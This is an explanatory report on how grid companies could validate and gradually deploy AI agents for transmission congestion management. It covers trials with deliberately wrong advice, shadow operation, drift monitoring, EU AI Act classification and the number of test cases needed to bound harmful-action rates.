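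AI4REALNET, which supported the user study and Koster's published paper, plans more sessions. Its InteractiveAI interface shows the state of the grid, risk notifications, and suggestions that operators can adopt. According to CORDIS, the project has protocols for using this interface to measure workload, trust and user experience. The project's report for the year to September 2025 gives no results from operators. A February 2026 presentation to LF Energy lists further software releases planned for March and September 2026 and March 2027.

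### A trial with planted errors

A stronger trial would deliberately include wrong advice. It should take place in a training simulator, where accepting a bad plan cannot harm the real grid. Operators should know beforehand that some advice will be wrong, but not how much or when.

Other industries offer models for such a trial. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes an experiment in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Its 92 participants worked in four groups of 23 with different levels of support. Only one group had an AI decision-support system, which allowed the AI's contribution to be compared with that of simpler aids, such as on-screen procedures. The participants had training in chemical engineering, but their average age was 25 and only some knew control-room operations, so the findings may not apply to senior grid operators.

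A grid company with eight senior operators has too few to form groups of 23, so each operator could handle some situations with AI advice and others without it, in random order. Without advice, they would still have their usual forecasts and simulation tools. Evaluators should also calculate what would have happened if the AI tool's first plan had gone ahead without review. Combining operators and AI is worthwhile if operators with advice do better than both operators without it and the AI tool alone.

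The planted errors should resemble those that would reach an operator in practice. A simulation check would already have blocked a plan that obviously overloads a line, so the trial needs errors that pass the check:

- **Wrong input.** The plan assumes that a power station is producing nothing, as its schedule states, while live measurements show 70 MW.
- **A missing fault.** The plan relieves the congestion, but a fault outside the tool's list would now overload another line.
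- **An unavailable switch.** The plan uses a switch at a substation where a maintenance crew is working.
- **A missed remedy.** The tool offers no effective plan, although the operator could find one.

Every error must be discoverable from the information available in the simulator. Otherwise the trial would test luck.

The share of wrong advice in the trial has to be a compromise. Operators will soon distrust all the advice if half of it is wrong, but if only 5% is wrong, as in the first example, the trial will produce few errors to study. Suppose 16 operators from several companies each handle 40 situations, 20 of them with advice, and the advice is wrong in two of those 20, giving 32 encounters with wrong advice in total. If operators accept the wrong advice in 13 of these, the measured acceptance rate is 41%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 58%. At 15 minutes per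 situation, each operator would already need ten hours.

Evaluators should also test operators under high workload, since Koster's observations suggest that operators then have less time to check. To raise the workload, evaluators could simulate a second line overloading while the operator waits for a producer's answer, or a call from a maintenance crew. With only 16 encounters in each workload condition, the trial could detect a large difference in over-reliance but not a moderate one. Recording whether operators opened the detailed loading table and the substation drawing would help, because operators skip checks much more often than they accept errors.

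The simulation should continue after an operator accepts a bad plan. Evaluators can then measure how long the operator takes to notice the problem and how long the grid breaches the N-1 rule. They should also record how the operator responds to the next few pieces of advice, because an operator who has just been misled may reject good plans. In another test, evaluators could disable the tool halfway through a congested afternoon to see whether operators still understand the situation well enough to continue without it.

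The same trial could compare two ways of presenting advice, with a single recommendation in half the situations and several plans with their pros and cons in the other half. This would test Leyli-abadi and colleagues' argument that a choice of plans limits over-reliance. They also want tools to support operators' learning, so evaluators could repeat the part without AI advice after a year. If operators who use the tool have become worse at planning without it, but colleagues who don't use it have not, loss of skill is a likely explanation.

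Grid research does not yet show how often operators accept wrong advice. Aviation has more experience with the problem. SafeTeam, an aviation research project on digital assistants, calls the out-of-the-loop effect well documented and warns that poorly designed assistants can increase complacency. This is a good reason to run the trial, but it does not show how often grid operators would accept wrong advice, since they often have minutes or hours to decide where a pilot may have seconds.

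### Operators as designers and reviewers

Operators can improve both the tool and the trial. They know which information they check before trusting a plan, and which reminders would only distract them during an emergency. In Koster's study, operators complained that forecasts were too infrequent to be very useful in real time. A tool could therefore show how old its data is and mark any power station whose measured output differs from its schedule. In the incident with the undeclared 70 MW, such a mark might have spared the operator much of the search.

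Tests with operators can also settle disagreements between developers. The lead engineer who reviewed Koster's mock-up thought the optimisation should ideally run by itself once someone has set its limits, while Koster wants operators to guide it repeatedly. Their guidance could add knowledge that the tool lacks, or it could just give busy people another task. Operators would have to try both versions. There is some precedent for involving them early, as Koster and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sahel, Mackay and Marot on participatory design with grid operators.

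For the alarm task, operators could replace the researchers' assumptions with measurements. Marot and colleagues chose 35 minutes as the ideal warning time and noted that later competitions might adjust it. Timing operators as they investigate realistic alarms would show how much warning they need, whether 15 minutes or an hour. Operators could also redraw the three alarm areas to match how they divide up the grid.

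Before a trial, operators should review the planted errors and agree on which plans would be acceptable in each situation. These reviewers cannot also be test subjects, because they know the answers. Losing even two of eight participants matters, so the reviewers might be retired operators or staff from another grid company. It would also help to include someone from outside the field. Koster found that working closely with experts kept the design realistic but made it harder to question the experts' assumptions.

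## Introducing an agent in stages

A simulator cannot reproduce every fault in live data, and, as Viebahn and colleagues noted in 2022, a power grid can never be shut down to test the whole system. Grid companies can instead expand an agent's role in stages, collecting evidence at each stage before moving to the next. The seven steps below come from several projects, none of which has documented all of them.

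| Stage | What the agent may do | Who can stop it | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past days | Compute plans for days that are over | Evaluators | Good results that depend on hindsight |
| Training simulator | Advise operators on a simulated grid | The instructor | Habits that suit only the simulator |
| Shadow operation | Read live data and store proposals that no operator sees | Engineers | Extra load on the control room's data systems |
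| Advice on a small area | Show plans to operators | The operator, by ignoring the advice | Over-reliance on a wrong plan |
| Advice on a wider area | Show plans for more substations or at more times of day | The operator, or the company area by area | Plans that are safe separately but not together |
| Execution after approval | Send switching orders that an operator has approved | The operator, until the last order goes out | Approval out of habit, or of a plan that is out of date |
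| Automatic action within fixed limits | Act on listed equipment without asking | The operator, by switching it off | Repeated errors before anyone can react |

### Replay and the training simulator

In a replay, evaluators record each plan with its computing time, the version of the grid model and the data available at the time, so that they can repeat the run. Replay covers more rare situations than any other stage. Five years of records contain about 1,800 days, including storms and outages that may not occur during a year of live testing.

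*Multi-Stage Transmission Line Flow Control Using Centralized and Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) tested learning agents on planning cases that the grid company in Zhejiang, China, uses in its own operation. One agent adjusts generators over a wide area. If lines remain overloaded, a second stage transfers load at local substations. A company's own cases are a better test than a textbook grid, but they don't show how the agents would handle live data, which may arrive late or incomplete.

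Evaluators can also alter the replayed days. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) did this on simulated days in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, using the enliteAI agent that won the 2022 competition. They let the agent plan topology actions, then changed the wind output in four ways without letting it revise the plans. One change raised all wind output by 10%, and another lowered it by 10%. The other two raised it by 25% in one half of the grid and lowered it by 25% in the other.

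More than 75% of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing. A small share left lines much more heavily loaded than doing nothing would have, and these failures were more common and often worse than on the unaltered days. Redispatch, which the agent could not use in this test, might have relieved some of the extra loading. Fuxjäger and colleagues suggest building the same analysis into the operator's tool so that it can flag fragile plans before anyone relies on them.

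The training simulator adds operators and the control-room software. It is the last stage at which people can carry out a bad plan without consequences, so the trial with planted errors should take place here. Engineers can also connect real control equipment to a simulated grid, a method called hardware-in-the-loop testing. NESO's *Distributed ReStart* (2023), a report from Britain's electricity system operator on restarting a grid after a blackout, calls this method a necessary part of testing zone controllers. The method lets the complete system run in a closed loop and tests the interfaces between parts from different vendors. Restarting a grid is a different task from relieving congestion, but a congestion agent's orders must pass through similar interfaces.

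### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the agent receives live data but nobody in the control room sees its proposals. Evaluators store every input as it arrived, the agent's proposal, the result of the simulation check and what the operator did. They should also log runs that failed or finished too late, since these may occur on the most congested evenings.

Only this stage shows how the agent handles late, missing and contradictory data while operators still make their decisions without it. In the incident Koster observed at TenneT, a facility had declared an output of 0 MW but was producing 70 MW. A shadow log of that day would show whether an agent detected the conflict or kept planning with the wrong forecast.

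The weakness of shadow operation is that the grid follows the operator's decisions. Suppose the agent proposes a busbar split at 9:00 and the operator leaves the busbar closed. At 9:05 the agent sees the closed busbar and proposes the split again. By 10:00 the log may contain 12 identical proposals that represent one decision, but no evidence of what the agent would have done after the split. Evaluators can partly fill this gap by copying the 9:00 state into a simulator and letting the agent run the copy for several hours with the recorded demand and generation.

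How long a shadow run should last depends on how often and when the area is congested. With 40 congested days a year, a three-month run would include ten on average, but it might include none if the congestion comes from summer sunshine and the run lasts from November to January.

Commercial timetables can be too short for shadow operation to cover all four seasons. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026), from the European electricity industry association, describes an assistant by the vendor Enline that uses a language model to choose which control-room analyses to run. The assistant then makes recommendations, and the operator keeps the final authority. The project takes about 12 months from start to full rollout, and that includes connecting the existing tools and tuning the system, followed by shadow operation and an assisted pilot.

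The vendor reports that operators' decision time fell by 40–65% and that they accepted 70–85% of recommendations. Eurelectric's summary does not give the number of operators or the baseline. The acceptance rate does not measure accuracy, because operators may have accepted wrong advice.

### Advice on a small area

TenneT restricted the first version of GridOptions to nine substations and, in the first deployment, to a fixed shortlist of plans. Viebahn and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper that searching for new plans every day took too long, mainly because of the power-flow calculations, and that a new set every day could have overloaded operators, who would have had to understand each unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it.

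The developers therefore run the search offline on many past days. They evaluate promising new plans with the operators and update the shortlist less often, for example once a month. The researchers also involved operators throughout development, because people used to software that identifies problems may not trust software that proposes solutions.

A shortlist also makes validation easier. Twenty-five new plans a day would be about 750 a month, far too many for specialists to check for short-circuit currents or unreliable switches, but they could check a shortlist of 25 once a month. The drawback is that the best plan for a given day may not be on the list. Evaluators can measure this loss by running the full search afterwards. If the best listed plan reached an N-1 loading of 98% and the search finds one at 91%, using the shortlist reduced the margin but kept the grid within limits. If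 the figures are 106% and 97%, no listed plan kept the grid within limits, although one outside the list would have.

At this stage, evaluators should record which plans operators open, choose, change and reject, and their reasons. They can also compare predictions with measurements for the first time, because operators now carry out some of the agent's plans. Suppose a line's predicted loading after a busbar split was 88%, but the measured loading is 93%. Evaluators can repeat the calculation with the generation and demand that actually occurred. If the result is 93%, the forecast was wrong. If it is still 88%, the error is probably in the grid model or the line measurement.

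Fuxjäger and colleagues show how to turn an autonomous agent into an adviser. Their software monitors the grid and searches for actions when it predicts that a line will exceed its limit. It gives the operator a ranked list of actions, with information on N-1 security, and the operator can test each one in a power-flow simulation. An action takes effect only after the operator confirms it. The software produces its recommendations in less than three seconds, which leaves the operator most of the available time to check them.

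The prototype ran on a simulated grid, and the paper reports no trial with operators. The agent's earlier competition results do not apply to this use because the simulator carried out its chosen action immediately, whereas an operator may take ten minutes or prefer the third action on the list. Evaluators should therefore test the agent with realistic delays and with actions other than the one it ranks first.

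Operators can also set how strongly the agent prefers switching to redispatch, using a parameter α between 0 and 1. The researchers tested five settings on 246 simulated days with congestion:

| α | Congestion remaining, compared with no action | Switching, compared with α = 1 | Redispatch, compared with α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 3% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 57% | 20% |
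| 0.75 | 0.37% | 85% | 3% |
| 1 | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

Raising the setting from 0.25 to 0.5 barely changes the remaining congestion but increases switching about twentyfold. Raising it from 0.75 to 1 leaves 14 times as much congestion. An operator who changes the setting is in effect using a different agent, so each permitted setting needs its own validation.

### Advice on a wider area

TenneT's developers say GridOptions could be extended to cover more substations, help plan maintenance outages, work closer to real time, and use line switching and redispatch. If a company introduces several of these extensions at once and the results get worse, it will be hard to tell which one is responsible. Projects under an EU funding call, CORDIS's *Large scale operational validation and upscaling of state-of-the-art (Generative) AI tools*, are expected to validate AI tools at demonstration sites and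 on the operational grid as well as scale them up.

Plans for neighbouring areas can interfere with each other. Suppose a line between two areas has 50 MW to spare. One area's plan adds 40 MW of flow and the other's adds 30 MW. Each plan passes a simulation check on its own, but together they overload the line by 20 MW. The tool therefore has to check the plans in combination and repeat the check whenever an operator changes one of them.

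This stage is the first test of the agent with people and substations that played no part in its development. The operators who tested GridOptions were senior staff who already used it, and new users may misread a display that the first users helped design. Evaluators should record results separately for each area and group of users, because good results in the original area could hide poor ones in the new one. The company can then withdraw the tool from one area and keep it in the others.

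Each additional tool also brings another screen. Viebahn and colleagues warn that a fragmented control room can overload operators and weaken their awareness of the grid. A tool that helped in a small test might therefore distract operators once several similar tools run beside it.

### Execution after approval

When software carries out an approved plan, operators no longer enter each switching order by hand. This saves time but removes a chance to notice errors. The log should show when the plan appeared, when the operator approved it, how old its data was, and when each breaker confirmed its new position. If operators regularly approve complicated plans within two seconds, they are probably not checking them.

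A plan can also go out of date before the operator approves it. Suppose the agent calculates a plan from data at 13:58, a nearby line fails at 14:01, and the operator approves the plan at 14:02. The software should repeat the simulation check just before sending the first order and cancel the plan if the result has changed by more than a set margin.

Plans with several switching operations need a check of each intermediate state. If a plan moves three breakers and the second fails to respond, the grid is left in an unintended topology. Stopping there or reversing the first operation may be worse than continuing. Before approving a plan, the operator should therefore see what the software will do after a failure at each step.

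Only this stage shows how reliably approved actions are carried out on real breakers. Simulated breakers normally move on command, while real ones can be slow, locked for maintenance or wrongly labelled. A company could begin with actions that are easy to reverse, such as opening one busbar coupler when the grid has ample margin.

### Automatic action within fixed limits

Some congestion controllers already act without approval. RTE's adaptive zone controllers, known by the French abbreviation NAZA, can reduce renewable generation across a zone of the grid. They use optimisation and do not learn from operators.

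RTE introduced them because it now builds less grid capacity for rare peaks in wind and solar output. According to RTE (2025), it accepts occasional curtailment instead and compensates the producers. The French energy regulator CRE's *Développement d’un réseau électrique intelligent* (2025) cites RTE's estimate that this strategy avoided about €1.8 billion of investment between 2021 and 2024. The curtailment cost about €15 million a year.

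The controllers use model predictive control, which calculates a sequence of actions over a short horizon, applies the first, measures the result and calculates again. In *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025), each controller is limited to about ten substations and to corrective actions, which it takes within seconds. The control centre plans days to minutes ahead, sets the controllers' targets and remains responsible for preventive actions. Protective relays in the substations work independently within milliseconds.

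An RTE battery project shows how the work might be divided in practice. *Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries* describes a local controller that sends orders to a battery and to power plants every five seconds. The controller has no forecast, so a higher-level scheduler runs the N-1 analysis and discharges the battery in advance when it expects congestion. The controller also uses temporary line limits. If a line may carry an overload for ten minutes, the controller has up to 120 rounds of measurement and correction to remove it.

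RTE and its partners moved towards automatic control gradually:

- **Simulation.** *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment* (2018) tested a predictive controller in representative simulated scenarios.
- **A simple first version.** Panciatici, in *(R)evolution of Power Systems*, planned to begin with "myopic conservative control" and add forecasts and predictive control later.
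- **Experimental sites.** RTE planned three batteries for 2020, each in a small zone. The first came online in July 2021, according to Colthorpe (2021), in *French grid operator’s ‘software-controlled battery experiment’ begins*.
- **Wider use.** CRE counted three NAZA controllers at the end of 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024. Its targets add 10 in 2025, 10 in 2026 and 15 in each of the next two years, which would make 65.

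The controllers receive measurements and send curtailment orders over RTE's existing remote-control network, so a correct order may never arrive. A simulation of the grid alone would miss this failure. Giraud, Bonhomme and Rahmoun (2026), in *Use of co-simulation for zonal congestion management systems*, built two test platforms that link simulators of the grid, the communications network and the controller. They used these to examine whether the existing network is suitable and whether another design would withstand failures better.

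NAZA is a useful precedent for limiting an automatic agent, but it is weak evidence that a learned topology agent would be safe. Reducing output behind an overloaded line has a fairly predictable effect, while a busbar split can increase the current it was meant to reduce. Panciatici's design also included switching, but CRE describes the controllers in service as devices for reducing renewable output.

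Grid Mind, a reinforcement learning agent for voltage control proposed by Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019), is closer to a learned agent in live use. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* reports a related prototype in the control centre of the grid company in Jiangsu, China. The prototype exchanges data with the company's control software every five minutes and calculates an action in under 20 milliseconds. Its task is to regulate voltages and reduce losses without overloading lines, so congestion is a constraint rather than the main problem.

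The evidence for the Jiangsu prototype comes from calculations on real grid snapshots, so it is closer to shadow operation than to a record of automatic control. *Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Voltage Control for Power Grid Operations* presents Grid Mind's control strategies as support for operators. Neither shows that a learned agent has relieved congestion on a real grid without human approval.

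### Frequent updates and repeated validation

Developers will want to improve an agent as they learn from each stage. Viebahn and colleagues (2022) argue that the usual division into separate phases, each with its own data, code, staff and tests, makes this slow. First, small research teams work on standard test grids without direct help from operations experts. An outside company then develops a product with real grid models and past data, consulting those experts occasionally. Finally, the grid company or its software supplier installs the product with live data.

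The researchers propose a continuous cycle in which all three phases share these resources. For example, an operator might discover that a plan relies on a switch that staff can operate only on site. In a cycle, developers could exclude the switch within weeks and add the case to the tests for all later versions, whereas with separate phases the correction may have to wait for the next development contract. Grid companies have a particular responsibility for the test environment, because only they have access to the real grid and can report what happens there.

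The argument for shorter feedback is convincing, but the paper includes no measured comparison of the two approaches. Frequent updates also make validation harder, because each new version may behave differently from the one that passed the tests. If evaluators wanted 100 congested days of live data for every version, and the area had 40 such days a year, testing each version would take two and a half years. If developers released a new version every month, each would run on only about three congested days before being replaced.

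Companies can reduce this conflict by testing where the versions differ. Suppose the old and new versions make the same proposal in 960 of 1,000 stored situations. Engineers can concentrate on the other 40. If the new version does better in 37 of these but creates an N-1 breach in three, it isn't ready for release, even though its average is better. A version that passes can run in shadow operation while operators continue to use the old one. The company should keep some test days hidden from the developers, who might otherwise tune each version to the stored cases.

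TenneT's shortlist is another compromise. Developers can change the search algorithm at any time, but operators see new plans only after a review. Agents that keep learning in use are harder to manage. The Jiangsu prototype is trained both offline and, periodically, online, so its behaviour can change without a conventional software release. A cautious company would keep the version in use fixed and treat each retrained agent as a new version.

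### Drift, retesting and return to manual operation

An agent's test results can also become outdated even if its software stays the same. This is called drift, and it happens when the grid, the data or the operators' behaviour no longer matches the test conditions.

In France, for example, CRE reports that low-voltage solar capacity on the network of Enedis, the main distribution company, grew from 5.5 GW in 2021 to 11.5 GW in 2024. Most small installations lack the equipment for remote curtailment, and in some places the generation that grid companies can control is no longer enough to resolve the congestion. Suppose a zone controller could reduce output by 40 MW when the largest expected overload was 30 MW. If new rooftop panels raise that overload to 50 MW, the controller can no longer remove it, even if it works as it did in the tests.

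Monitoring should catch such changes before they cause a failure. One useful signal is the difference between predicted and measured loading after each action. Suppose this difference averaged zero during validation, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The average over 25 actions then has a standard error of 3/√25, or 0.6 points. If measured loadings average two points higher than predicted over those actions, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

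Evaluators can also track how often the simulation check blocks a proposal, how often the agent finds no effective plan, and how many situations fall outside the range of the test data. They also need to monitor operators' behaviour, because if operators accept more advice and spend less time on it, the agent may have improved or the operators may have stopped checking the advice.

Some changes should trigger a retest without waiting for a signal:

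| Change | Why earlier results may no longer apply | Suitable retest |
|---|---|---|
| New line or substation | Power takes different routes | Replay on the updated grid, then shadow operation |
| New solar park or battery | Flows may leave the tested range | Replay with the new output, including forecast errors |
| Updated grid model or line limits | Predicted loadings change | Recalculation of stored cases and comparison with measurements |
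| New version or setting of the agent | Its choices may change | Stored cases, then shadow operation beside the old version |
| New control software or communications | Data or orders may arrive late | Training simulator with real equipment |
| Another automatic controller nearby | Both may act on the same generators | Joint simulation of the two controllers |

The French companies have encountered the last of these problems. Enedis is extending Reflex, a project that uses curtailment to fit more renewable generation onto its transformers, while RTE installs more NAZA controllers. CRE required the two companies to make the systems compatible throughout the country by 1 January 2026.

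During a retest, the company can move the agent back to an earlier stage. An agent that normally carries out approved plans could return to giving advice, or to shadow operation if the change is large. Reinstalling the previous version helps only if the new version caused the problem. If a new power line has changed the flows, the previous version will be outdated too.

Operators must also be able to manage without any version of the agent. Switching it off does not restore the original topology, so they may be left with several split substations they did not choose. The company should therefore store a safe route back to the reference topology for each plan and recalculate it as conditions change. Operators also need regular practice in taking over, ideally on a congested afternoon simulated in the training simulator.

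The software can request a handover when it detects a problem, such as missing data or a measured effect opposite to the one predicted. Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes a use case behind AINETUS in which an assistant moves from simulation to real operation. The assistant alerts the operator when data limitations prevent full autonomy.

A request for help is of little use if the operator has only seconds to respond. The 2021 alarm competition assumed that an operator ideally needs 35 minutes' warning, while RTE's battery controller was designed to send orders every five seconds. If such a controller loses its data and releases its curtailment orders, the generators may return to full output and overload the line again. The controller therefore needs a safe automatic response, such as holding the last orders until an operator has checked the grid.

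## Results to require before wider use

Before an agent moves to the next stage of use, someone has to decide which results are good enough. European law will require companies to set test thresholds in advance for some grid software, but the companies will choose the values themselves.

### When a congestion tool counts as high-risk

Most of the technical requirements in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply only to "high-risk" systems. In electricity supply, an AI system is high-risk if its provider intends it to be used as a safety component. A grid company that develops a tool for its own control room also counts as a provider.

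*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

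Congestion agents are a borderline case. Relieving an overload protects the line and can prevent a cascade, which sounds like a safety purpose, but choosing the cheapest of several secure plans sounds like optimisation. Because the provider determines the intended purpose, two companies could describe the same program differently. The failure test is harder to avoid, since a program that operates breakers by itself could black out a region if it malfunctioned.

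The Commission published draft guidelines on these questions on 19 May 2026. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, they add the condition that the company using the system must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. They also list six safety functions, one of which is controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function. Software that sets the targets of automatic zone controllers might therefore qualify even if it never sends a switching order.

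The examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page do not settle whether a decision-support tool is high-risk. The page classes a tool as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or grid stability, but excludes anomaly detection when an operator checks the results, as operators do with most decision-support tools. It also excludes a tool that warns the control centre of a likely outage, because the tool is one precaution among several and the operator decides what to do.

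None of the examples is a program that proposes switching. By analogy, a tool like GridOptions is probably not high-risk while it only advises, and an agent that acts without approval probably is. An agent that acts only after approval could be classified either way. An agent may therefore become high-risk as its role grows, and a company that starts keeping the required records only then will lack them for the earlier stages. A company also cannot assume that a tool is exempt because it does not learn, since the Omnibus lists systems based on "search and optimisation" among the types of AI that assessment bodies may examine.

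The high-risk requirements for electricity supply now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. An electricity supply system already in use by December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Lawyers would have to decide whether state-owned grid companies count as public authorities. The exemption is of little use to a company that plans to expand its agent's role, because adding automatic execution could well be a significant change.

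The guidelines may also change. The Commission has promised the final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

### Rules without a pass mark

*Article 9* of the AI Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before use against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, so a company may not choose the threshold after running the tests. *Article 15* requires resilience to errors and faults and an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Under *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, but none of these provisions contains a number.

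Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, has the same gap. It does not specify how much wrong advice the people overseeing a system may accept before their oversight counts as inadequate. Providers must enable those people to understand the system's limits and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They must also be able to override the system and bring it to a halt in a safe state, as quoted in SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Implementation Guide*.

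The numerical requirements in grid rules apply to the grid, not to the agent. The EU's 2017 rulebook for transmission grids requires N-1 simulations at least every 15 minutes. In North America, the TOP-001 standard of the reliability organisation NERC requires an assessment of real-time conditions at least every 30 minutes. The grid company must meet these requirements whether a person or a program chose the last action. These rules do not limit how often a program may propose a bad action that an operator then rejects.

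A company could set thresholds for properties that technical standards define. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) connect the measures in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* to ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on the robustness of AI. The standard defines properties such as stability, but they point out that it mainly suits classification and regression and lacks performance metrics. Their measures supply some of the missing metrics, including the number of steps a disturbed agent keeps the grid running.

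Some of the deliberate attacks change the agent's readings by at most 10%. Earlier research found that state estimation, the calculation control rooms use to clean up their measurements, cannot detect changes up to that size. This suggests requiring that an agent cause no N-1 breach when its readings are wrong by an amount the control room would not notice.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues similarly find that the AI Act and the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI are useful for assessing safety and trustworthiness in general, but still need to be specialised for critical systems.

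### The GridData framework

The European research project GridData, which began in June 2025, is developing a common way to test grid software. *A Test and Validation Framework for Grid Data Analytics* (Kok, van den Brom and colleagues, 2026) presents a first draft from the Dutch measurement institute VSL, Delft University of Technology and the distribution company Alliander. Its example is a program that forecasts the next day's load at a point in the grid.

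The draft argues that testing such a program once on a limited set of inputs is not enough, because its inputs keep changing and developers may retrain it. It therefore combines tests of past performance with continuous monitoring of the input data, an analysis of uncertainty and a review of how the software was developed. It also includes a search for the largest error, in which evaluators vary each input within its range of uncertainty.

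Even correcting data can cause errors. If a technician fixes a meter that has always read 5% too high, a model trained on the old readings may become less accurate. Past remedial actions also distort the training data, as they do in a replay. If operators always prevented overloads, the records contain none, and a model trained on them may never predict one.

The researchers also show that the choice of metric can change the result. They compared two forecasting models on Alliander data covering 55 load measurements. In preliminary results, the models were about equally accurate when each gave a single predicted value, but one was better at predicting the range of likely values. A company that measured only single-value accuracy would have seen no reason to prefer that model.

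The framework sets no pass mark. It covers forecasting and the detection of grid events but not agents that choose actions, which would still need closed-loop tests. The project plans good practice guides, according to INRIM, the Italian measurement institute that hosts the project's website. Full test reports are due by May 2028, five months after the AI Act's requirements begin to apply. Companies that need thresholds before then will have to set their own.

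### No worse than operators, better than operators, or an absolute limit

One possible standard is that an agent must do no worse than human operators. Society already accepts the risk of human decisions, and an agent that meets this standard does not make the grid less secure. The agent is also not penalized for failing to relieve an overload that operators could not relieve either.

The main weakness of requiring an agent to match human operators is that nobody has published how often operators take harmful actions or miss remedies. An agent could also match the operators' average while failing in new ways. A program installed in five control rooms could make the same mistake in all five, whereas operators make different mistakes from one another. Matching operators is also a low standard in situations they handle badly, as at Landesbergen in 2006.

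"No worse" also needs a margin, because no test can prove that two rates are identical. Suppose operators relieve 90% of congested cases, and the company would accept an agent that relieves at least 85%. If the agent is really as good as the operators, a test with an 80% chance of showing that it meets this standard, at the usual 95% confidence, needs about 450 cases from the agent and 450 from the operators. Rare events require an impractical number of cases. If operators take a harmful action in one case per 1,000, showing that an agent's rate is below two per 1,000 needs over 12,000 cases from each.

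A stricter standard requires the agent to do better than operators. A new tool costs money, takes time to learn and may weaken operators' skills, so a company can reasonably ask what it gains in return. But the standard is hard to meet where operators already do well. If operators relieve congestion in 96% of cases and the agent does so in 97%, a test needs about 4,200 cases from each to have the same chance of detecting the difference. The standard could also exclude an agent that makes equally secure plans in a tenth of the time. An agent that is better on average because it saves money on ordinary days may still be worse on the most dangerous ones.

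An absolute security limit, such as requiring that fewer than one in 1,000 of an agent's actions be harmful, does not depend on what operators achieve. The argument for it is that an overloaded line causes the same damage whoever overloaded it, and the N-1 rule already works this way. Evaluators can apply it without a human baseline, and different companies can use the same limit. However, an agent can fail because of situations that have no remedy, like the faulty test in which losing one line always caused a cascade. An agent could also meet the limit by ordering far too much redispatch. If the limit is looser than what operators achieve, an agent can pass and still make the grid less secure.

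A company can set an absolute limit on harmful actions, because the agent can nearly always do nothing instead. It can require results no worse than operators' for missed remedies and the worst days, where the achievable result depends on the situation. Requiring better results than operators' is a sensible way to test whether the tool is worth its cost, but a poor test of safety. In each comparison, the operators should work once with the agent and once without it, because the company is choosing between those two options as long as people remain involved.

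### How many cases a test needs

Suppose an agent takes a harmful action with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent. The probability of seeing no harmful action in n cases is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Showing that the agent takes a harmful action in fewer than one in 1,000 cases requires about 3,000 cases without one. An area with 100 independent congested cases a year would take 30 years to produce that many. A year of 100 cases without a harmful action shows only that the rate is probably below 3%.

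A single harmful action makes the test much longer:

| Harmful actions seen | 95% upper bound | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Years at 100 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 | 30 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 | 47 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 | 63 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7,800 | 78 |

A good agent can fail such a test by bad luck. An agent whose true rate is one harmful action in 10,000 cases, a tenth of the permitted rate, has a 26% chance of at least one in 3,000 cases. The company should decide in advance whether one harmful action ends the test or extends it to 4,700 cases. Otherwise it may be tempted to keep testing until the result looks good.

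Five-minute steps from the same afternoon are not independent, so companies would be wrong to count each one towards the 3,000. The steps share the same weather, nearly the same topology and the same errors in the forecast and the grid model. If a switch position is wrong in the model at 12:00, it is probably still wrong at 12:05. A congested afternoon from 12:00 to 16:00 has 48 steps, so counting every step in 100 such afternoons would give 4,800, and the formula would wrongly give a bound of 0.06%.

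Statisticians correct for this with the effective number of cases:

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of steps in each afternoon, and r is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same). If r is 0.8, the 4,800 steps are equivalent to about 124 independent cases, and the bound rises from 0.06% to 2.4%. Counting each afternoon as one case is simpler and safer. Even whole days can be too closely related to count separately, for example during a ten-day heatwave or while the same line is out for three weeks of maintenance.

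Pooling results from several areas also saves time. Ten areas with 100 cases a year each would provide 3,000 cases in three years. But the bound would then apply to the average across the ten areas, and the agent could perform far worse in an area with an unusual layout.

### Replay, targeted simulation and the simulation check

Waiting 30 years for enough cases is impractical, so the evidence has to come from several sources. Replaying five years of records would provide about 500 cases at 100 a year. If the agent proposes one harmful action in those 500 cases, the upper bound on its rate of harmful proposals is 0.95%. Going back further adds cases, but from a grid with less solar and wind power. Evaluators can also vary the forecasts for each day, which may reveal new weaknesses. However, six versions of 500 days are not 3,000 independent cases, because the six versions of each day share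 the same topology and much of the same weather.

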